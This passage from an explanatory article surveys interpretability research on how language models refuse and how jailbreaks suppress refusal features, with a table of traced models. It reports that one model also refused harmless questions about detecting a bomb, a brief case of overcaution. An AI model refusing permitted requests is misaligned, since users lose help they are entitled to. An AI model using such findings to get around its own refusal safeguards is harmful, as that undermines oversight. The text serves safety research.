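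Yeo and colleagues' experiment is only a partial test of that idea. They left out jailbreaks that the model refused, so a probe could do well by labeling every unusually worded prompt harmless. They also trained the ordinary probe to recognize harmful requests, not to predict refusals, and it might do better if trained on examples of both refusal and compliance. On plainly harmful requests in Llama, the ordinary probe was the more accurate of the two (97%, compared with 83%). Their earlier comparison is better evidence that the refusal features track refusal, because the features lost about four times as much activity in successful jailbreaks as in failed ones.

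These results fit an argument in *Position*, a 2026 ICML paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. The spaced-letter jailbreak is an example of discovery. Its graph contained surprisingly little about making a bomb, which led researchers to find that the model also refuses harmless questions about detecting one. They could confirm this with ordinary prompts, whether or not the features are the model's true units. An explanation of how the model decides to refuse depends at least partly on the features being its true units.

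### Which models researchers have traced

The published traces discussed here cover a small range of models:

| Model | What researchers traced |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Refusals and a jailbreak, with attribution graphs and interventions |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B | Jailbroken responses, with attribution graphs |
| Gemma 3 1B | Circuits used to search for refusal features |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Paired graphs of attacks and harmless requests |
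| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Connections between attention heads and MLP layers |
| Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2 | Contributions of whole layers to the refusal direction |

None of these is a 2026 frontier model. Claude 3.5 Haiku was already a lightweight model when Anthropic released it in October 2024, and the largest of the open models, Mistral Small 3.2, has 24 billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues say their cases prove that certain mechanisms exist in one model. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate more widely but can't guarantee it. Gemma and Llama differed in several of the experiments, which is a reason for caution because they are much closer to each other in size and age than either is to a current frontier model.

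Extending the feature-based traces to other models would require training new transcoders for each one. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, for Gemma 2, the compute needed for this training grows much faster than the size of the model.
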